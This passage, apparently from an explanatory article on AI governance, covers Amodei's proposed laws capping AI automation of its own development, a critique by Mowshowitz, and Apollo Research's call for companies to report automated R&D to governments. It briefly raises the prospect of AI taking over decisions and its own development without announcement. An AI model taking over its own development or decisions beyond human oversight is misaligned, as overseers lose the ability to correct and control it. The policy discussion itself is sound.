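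In his follow-up essay in November, Amodei proposed laws that would include such a limit, to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. The laws would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A speed limit would still be useful if Amodei were wrong about that, because it would give people more time to find out.

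Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants AI companies to report to governments how much of their research and development they have automated. Governments could then see that machines were taking over decisions even if no company announced a handover. Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code by September, according to The Straits Times.
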